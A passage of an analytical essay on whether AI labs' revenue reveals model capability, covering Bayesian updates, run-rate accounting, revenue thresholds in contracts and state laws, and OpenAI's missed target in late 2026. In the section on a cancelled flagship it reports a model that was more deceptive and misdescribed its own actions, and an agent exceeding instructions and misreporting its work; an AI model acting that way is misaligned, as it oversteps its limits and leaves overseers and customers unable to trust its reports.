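Now suppose the developer's revenue instead passes $1 trillion a year, which had a 40% chance if the models are transformative and a 2% chance if they are not. The same calculation raises the estimate from 20% to about 83%.

| Evidence | Its probability if the models are transformative | Its probability if they are not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
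| Missed target | 30% | 60% | 11% |
| Missed target, with decoupling more likely | 45% | 60% | 16% |
| Missed target, with decoupling very likely | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Revenue above $1 trillion | 40% | 2% | 83% |
| Revenue above $1 trillion, with decoupling more likely | 20% | 2% | 71% |
| Revenue above $1 trillion, if easier to reach with weaker models | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A miss is twice as likely if the models are not transformative, so it halves the odds that they are. Revenue above $1 trillion is 20 times as likely if they are transformative, so it multiplies the odds by 20. A miss is weaker evidence because developers miss targets for many ordinary reasons, while few companies of any kind have ever come close to $1 trillion in sales.

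If decoupling is more likely, capable developers will miss their revenue targets more often, so a miss is weaker evidence of low capability. If they are as likely to miss as weak developers, a miss is no evidence either way. Decoupling has less effect on the evidence from high revenue. Even if it halves a transformative developer's chance of earning $1 trillion, revenue at that level still raises the estimated probability that a developer has transformative AI to 71%.

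Repeated misses are easy to overcount. Applying the rule twice lowers the estimate from 20% to about 6%, but this is valid only if the misses are independent. If a price war caused the first miss and is still going on, a second was likely however good the models are. The size of the target also matters, because a lab will probably miss an almost impossible one whether or not its models are highly capable.

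### When high revenue is misleading

In the last row of the table, $1 trillion of revenue leaves the observer with no better than even odds, because developers could also earn that much with weaker models. You and Bye think that if the labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion within a year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving in August 2027, because businesses would keep adopting existing models. The 2% in the example is for a single developer, but it might be too low if one company ended up with most of that market.

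Wasteful use also raises revenue. Suppose a model needs three attempts to finish a job and each costs $4 in tokens. A customer who values the job at $50 will pay the $12. If a better model succeeds on the first attempt at the same token price, the developer's revenue from the job falls to $4. Customers can also pay for agents to do work nobody needs, at least until they review their spending.

Industry revenue totals can count the same money twice when companies resell AI. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool and its maker passes $60 on to a lab, the two companies report $160 of revenue, although the programmer spent only $100. An estimate from the research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, removes such double counting and puts the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Revenue can also come from a company's own investments. Ehsan notes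 that some of what Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic returns to them as payment for cloud computing. This raises the cloud companies' revenue, not Anthropic's, but a lab could raise its own revenue in the same way by investing in its customers.

Accounting alone can change reported revenue substantially. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. In October she reported that the true figure was $50 billion. The higher figure used gross accounting, as Anthropic does, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. By the AI Futures Project's formula, the 40% difference is equivalent to 2.2 index points, or nearly two months of AI progress.

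Run rates can exaggerate a good month too. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. A one-off project that uses $500 million of tokens in those 28 days would add $6.5 billion to the run rate, though Anthropic would collect the $500 million only once. About $770 million of such usage would produce the whole $10 billion rise of October 2026. Anthropic says the figure can also include fees from customers it later finds broke its rules, and warns that run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

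### Money as a test in contracts and laws

#### The Microsoft and OpenAI definition of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once made profit part of their definition of AGI. The definition mattered because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI reached AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which cites a report in *The Information*, the AI had to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, around $100 billion or more.

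Because both conditions had to hold, a very profitable but ordinary product would not have counted as AGI. The profit condition could only delay recognition of a capable system. In the invented economy described earlier, equally capable AI brings one developer either $400 billion or $25 billion a year in revenue. If a tenth of that revenue is profit, and all of that profit counts toward the $100 billion, the developer meets the condition in two and a half years at the higher revenue and 40 years at the lower. A lab that spent all its revenue on compute would never meet it. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

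In October 2025, the companies changed the arrangement so that a panel would verify any claim of AGI. Under the new terms, according to Lockwood, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Such a panel could recognize a capable model that had earned no revenue, provided OpenAI let it examine the model.

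In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said their definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, they removed AGI from the terms on payments. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, its capped payments to Microsoft through 2030 are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026) traces the history of the AGI clause and concludes that these terms ended it. Dates and a payment cap are much easier to enforce than that clause because nobody has to decide how capable a model is.

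#### Revenue thresholds in state law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, uses compute to stand in for capability and revenue to measure company size. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for in-house use of models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has the same revenue threshold.

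SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it can miss a capable developer that is growing fast. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024. If these are run rates and growth was steady, the company took in about $390 million that year. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have been exempt from the heaviest duties throughout the year, although it was already one of the leading developers. Its 2025 revenue had reached nearly $4.6 billion by the time the law took effect in January 2026.

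Google and Meta are over the revenue threshold whatever their models earn, because their other revenue counts. A company without customers stays under it however capable its models become. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model above the compute threshold and used it only in-house, it would still have to send California some reports, such as those on serious safety incidents, but not its assessments of the risks from in-house use.

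## Telling weak capability from weak value capture

A developer can miss its revenue target because its models are poor, or because most of the value of good models goes to someone else. Revenue looks the same in both cases, so an observer also has to look at usage, the prices users pay, how rivals are doing, the rental price of compute, and how the models perform in direct tests.

### Signs of each explanation

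The table lists what an observer should see if one explanation accounts for most of a shortfall.

| Explanation | Usage of the developer's models | Prices | Rivals' sales | Compute rents | Direct capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | Flat or falling after customers try them | Discounts fail to win customers | Rise if rivals' models are better; otherwise also weak | Fall once investors stop paying for unused capacity | Poor results, above all on unfamiliar real work |
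| Slow adoption | High in a few firms, low in most | Steady | Also below plan | Soft if labs ordered capacity too early | Good |
| Open-weight competition | Falls at the lab, rises overall | Fall toward the cost of hosting | Hosting companies sell more | Firm, since hosts need chips too | Good, with open models close behind |
| Price decline | Rises, but by less than prices fall | Fall steeply | More tokens for little more money | Depend on whether usage grows faster than efficiency | Good, at a falling cost per task |
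| Value taken by compute owners | Limited by a shortage of chips | Steady or rising | Rise where the owners sell AI themselves | High | Good |
| Value taken by applications | Rises, mostly inside other companies' products | Token prices fall while the final customer pays the same | Application companies sell more | Little change | Good |
| Withheld models | Flat for customers, heavy in-house | Fall for the older models on sale | Rise if rivals release equally good models | High if the lab uses the chips for research | Internal models do much better than those on sale |
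| State control | Changes abruptly when an order takes effect | Set by a contract or a cap | Exempt or foreign rivals sell more | Fall if chips stand idle | Good, perhaps only in government tests |

Separate figures for usage and prices are much more informative than revenue alone. Suppose two developers each lose 20% of their revenue. At the first, usage falls by 20% while prices stay the same, which suggests that customers are leaving. At the second, usage doubles while prices fall to 40% of their old level, which suggests that the models are good but cheap.

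Rivals' sales show whether a problem affects one developer or all of them. If businesses are slow to adopt AI, every developer should sell less than it planned, whereas if one developer has fallen behind, the others should sell more. But a model that has fallen behind a rival's may still be good enough to transform an economy.

Direct tests should separate weak models from the other seven explanations, but only if they measure what customers need.

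### OpenAI's missed target in late 2026

OpenAI ended November 2026 with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal plan. That puts the plan at about $62.5 billion, which fits the reported goal of $70 billion by the end of December if OpenAI expected to grow about 12% a month. Growth stopped suddenly after a reported 50% increase between the second and third quarters, slightly more than Anthropic's 47% (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

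These figures come from anonymous sources in a single *Wall Street Journal* report, which also blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Other outlets disagree about how much blame the report assigned to it. Forlini writes "at least partially", Landymore writes "largely", and the *Guardian* article quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) uses "mostly".

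*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too soon and wrote confusing summaries. Testers also praised Astra, the larger model, for finding problems that other models had missed. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that some reviewers had missed substantial changes made in the last three or four days before the launch.

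Benchmark results look much better. In early November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. GPT-6 Astra, released two and a half months before GPT-6.2, had scored 169, so OpenAI gained about 5 points in a period when the usual trend would have added 3.

OpenAI's mathematical results from the same weeks are stronger evidence of capability. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, OpenAI released an AI-written proof on November 23 that VP ≠ VNP, shortly after Anthropic released its own. The question, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. The next day, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. These results show that OpenAI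 does not have weak AI, but it may have used models that it does not sell, and a proof does not help a customer who wants an agent to finish a spreadsheet.

#### Release dates and the flat months

GPT-6.2 cannot explain why revenue was flat in October, because it went on sale on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It was available for only the last two weeks of the two flat months. If OpenAI had been on plan at the end of September and had grown at the planned rate until the launch, its run rate would have reached about $59 billion. To leave revenue flat over the two months, GPT-6.2 would then have had to reduce annualized revenue by $9 billion in two weeks.

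The model's reception could matter more if OpenAI's plan relied on a jump in sales at launch. It could also explain why the company expects to miss its target for the whole fourth quarter, which includes December.

OpenAI had a strong model to sell in October. It had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also cut prices twice in the last ten days of September and cancelled the flagship model it had planned for October. These events came much closer to the start of the flat period than GPT-6.2 did.

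#### Lower prices

On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at no more than half the price of their predecessors. It credited improvements in inference and caching (storing text that a model has already processed), as Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*. A week later it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of Astra's token prices ($2 instead of $10 per million input tokens, and $10 instead of $50 per million output tokens). Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* that the new model equaled Astra's score on a software engineering benchmark at about a fifth of the cost.

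A lab can lose revenue to its own cheaper model. If a business that spends $100 a day on OpenAI's Astra moves 60% of that work to GPT-6.1 Sol, it then pays $40 for Astra and $12 for Sol, or $52 in all. It would have to use almost twice as much AI before OpenAI earned $100 a day from it again.

GPT-6.2 lowered the cost of work further. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Astra's token prices fell by 20% and that the new version beat its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A customer who pays by the token would therefore pay less than a third as much for the same tasks, and subscribers can complete more tasks for the same fee.

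Price cuts are not a complete explanation, because a lab that undercuts its rivals should win customers from them. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate instead rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October.

#### Customers lost to Anthropic

If OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies' combined run rate rose from $121 billion to $131 billion that month, or about 8%. At that rate, OpenAI would have reached $54 billion, while its plan implied about $56 billion. Lost market share would then account for about $4 billion of its $6 billion shortfall against the plan. Rounding or an unusually good month for Anthropic could have skewed these estimates, but they suggest that demand was still growing and that most of the growth went to Anthropic.

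Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, so it cannot have caused Anthropic's October growth. Opus 5.5 was already on sale, and the tester Forlini quotes preferred it to GPT-6.2 for coding. OpenAI's models may therefore have been worse for some valuable work even though they did well on benchmarks. That would make them weaker than a rival's models, but it would not show that AI in general can do little.

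#### The cancelled flagship

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the October launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. OpenAI had meant it to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. If the internal plan included sales of this model, some of the shortfall came from withholding it.

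In this case, withholding a model is hard to distinguish from having a weak one. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both dangerous and worth less to customers, who have to check everything it did.

#### Explanations that fit less well

Slow adoption should have held back Anthropic too. Open-weight models had a growing share of tokens on gateways, but few of the businesses in Ramp's data used them. Google's Neon model has been taking market share, but it was released only in late November, and Amazon's open model Ergo was released in December.

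A chip shortage may have limited OpenAI's sales in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, but a shortage is a less likely cause of the later weakness. A company short of chips would not normally offer cheaper models, because they attract usage it cannot serve, although OpenAI may have wanted to move customers from Astra to models that need fewer chips. In November, OpenAI also gave subscribers to the $200 plan access to its Ultrafast service for the first time, according to Keverenge. No known government order took OpenAI's models off the market in these months.

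Price cuts, lost market share and the missing October flagship therefore fit the dates best, and GPT-6.2 may have made matters worse at the end.

#### What the public record cannot settle

OpenAI has not published the number of tokens it sold in October and November or the average price it received. If that price fell by 30%, flat revenue would mean that usage rose by 43%, and falling prices would be the main problem. If the price did not change, flat revenue would mean that usage was flat too, and the more likely problem would be that the models did not appeal enough to customers.

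Revenue also may not have been completely flat. It could have grown 8%, from $48 billion to $52 billion, and both figures would still be "roughly $50 billion". According to Landymore, OpenAI's figure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of future usage, so it also depends on how the company makes that projection.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the 12 months to September 30, and about 250 had each brought at least $10 million. Similar counts from OpenAI for September and November would show whether its big customers left or stayed and spent less. Insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending, which suggests that most stayed.

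The shortfall does not immediately threaten OpenAI's research. According to Forlini, the company has $130 billion of cash and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the cash would last almost three years. But OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the valuation and the amount it sought, so the stalled revenue may already be making money harder to raise.

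### Comparing developers at one date

If revenue were a good guide to capability, developers with similar models would have similar revenue. The table compares such developers in November 2026, using the available figures closest to that date.

| Developer | Capability | Annualized revenue from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | $81 billion at the end of October |
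| OpenAI | About 174 | About $50 billion at the end of November |
| Google | Near the frontier in users' votes on LMArena | Not reported separately |
| Meta | One frontier-level model for sale, according to Patience | Not reported separately |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu | About 5 points below the leaders, if open-weight models still trail by four months | Under $1 billion each in late 2025 or 2026 |
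| Alibaba and ByteDance | Strong models, some of them closed | Not reported separately |

Anthropic appears to earn 62% more than OpenAI with an equally capable model, but most of the difference comes from accounting. On the gross basis that Anthropic uses, OpenAI's revenue was close to $70 billion in September, so Anthropic's $81 billion is only about 16% higher.

The Chinese developers earn much less than the AI Futures Project's formula linking revenue to index points predicts. By that formula, a developer 5 points behind another should earn a little less than half as much. OpenAI earns at least 50 times as much as any of the dedicated Chinese developers did when You and Bye checked. That difference would imply a gap of about 25 points, or 1.7 years of progress, but the actual gap is four months.

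Some of this difference may be out of date, since Zhipu and Moonshot raised prices in 2026 and may have grown quickly. But even a developer now earning $5 billion would appear to be a year behind OpenAI. Public benchmarks may also understate how far open-weight models trail. If the real gap is 10 points, the formula predicts OpenAI would earn less than five times as much.

The rest of the difference is probably weak value capture. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so hosting companies collect some of the payments. The developers also charge mostly low prices and have far less compute to serve customers. Because they don't have a lead, they may earn very little from models that would have led the market earlier in the year.

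Google and Meta cannot be placed on the scale. Ehsan reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter, but this includes ordinary cloud services and compute rented to Anthropic. Meta mostly uses AI to improve its advertising business. Epoch AI collects revenue data mainly for companies that do little besides AI, and had not yet covered Alibaba because so little information was available. Ranking developers by reported revenue will therefore leave out several of the strongest.

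### Better measures than one developer's revenue

#### Total AI spending

Total spending on AI would have been a better guide in October than OpenAI's revenue alone, because it does not change when a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. The latest estimate, from Exponential View in June, is about $175 billion a year for generative AI. Gartner's forecast for AI software and services in 2026 is almost six times as large, which shows how much the total depends on what counts as AI.

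Total spending on AI can stay flat while AI does far more work at lower prices, which is its main flaw as a measure of AI use. The total also leaves out AI that companies use in-house or bundle with other products.

#### Usage adjusted for quality

This measure corrects for falling prices. Statisticians could calculate it by dividing spending by a price index for AI of constant quality, as they do for computers. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 4.4-fold, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $131 billion at the end of October. If quality-adjusted prices fall by about half each year, as Zhu estimates, the amount of AI that customers bought rose about eightfold. If prices fall 13-fold each year, as Roodman and Bye found, it rose about 37-fold.

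The choice of price index is the main problem because it changes the result more than fourfold. Counting tokens avoids prices, but a token from a small model counts as much as one from Astra, and an agent stuck in a loop uses more tokens than one that finishes its work.

#### Compute rents

High compute rents suggest that someone expects to earn a lot from AI, whoever ends up with the money. In 2026, Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $8,400 a month per GPU, and Anthropic agreed to pay it about $3,850. These rents are very high, so they don't suggest that demand for AI is weak.

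But a lab can pay high rents with investors' money long before its models earn anything, and a shortage of power or memory chips would raise rents even if demand stayed the same. Long contracts also hide changes for years. Share prices react faster but reflect several kinds of news at once. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out compute, fell 12% the day after the report of OpenAI's shortfall, when investors were also reacting to the Senate testimony of Nvidia's chief executive.

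#### Real tasks completed

The share of real tasks that AI can finish is the most direct measure of capability, because it does not depend on who gets paid. In its November report on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated that its agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate had therefore doubled by the month when OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, which is further evidence that its AI had not stopped improving.

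The success rate is a flawed measure of progress because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they learn to hand over only suitable work, the rate rises without any improvement in the models. If they respond to better models by handing over harder work, the rate understates progress. Research at an AI lab is also unlike most jobs.

A fixed set of tasks avoids the first problem, but the results can still be misleading. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported by Newsroom America. Fable's result excluded nine tasks in which another model had intervened, and customers could not learn from the score about the loops and abandoned assignments that testers described. Outside evaluators could do better by collecting unpublished tasks from many occupations and paying people in those jobs to judge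 the results.

#### Research done by AI

Reports on how much of a lab's research is done by AI can reveal the capability of a model that the lab does not sell. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Measures based on sales could not detect such a change if the lab kept the model to itself.

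However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and the company was about to sell shares. "Led" is also vague, since an AI might direct many small experiments while people make the few decisions that matter. Outside auditors with access to the lab's records could check the figures, and a faster pace of new models would lend them some support.

#### Prices and jobs in exposed occupations

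If AI does much of the work in law or programming, the price of that work should eventually fall, even if the labs earn nothing from it. It would be strong evidence of capable AI if the price of a contract review fell from $1,000 to $60 with no loss of quality. Employment is harder to interpret, because cheaper software could raise demand enough to create more programming jobs, or it could put many programmers out of work.

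The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment. Business Standard reported in October that undergraduate enrollment in American computing programs fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, but this reflects students' expectations rather than what has happened to jobs. Interest rates, outsourcing and earlier overhiring also affect employment, so it may take years to isolate the effect of AI. Comparing occupations that AI can do with similar ones that it cannot would help, unless the displaced workers all move into the second group and lower wages there too.
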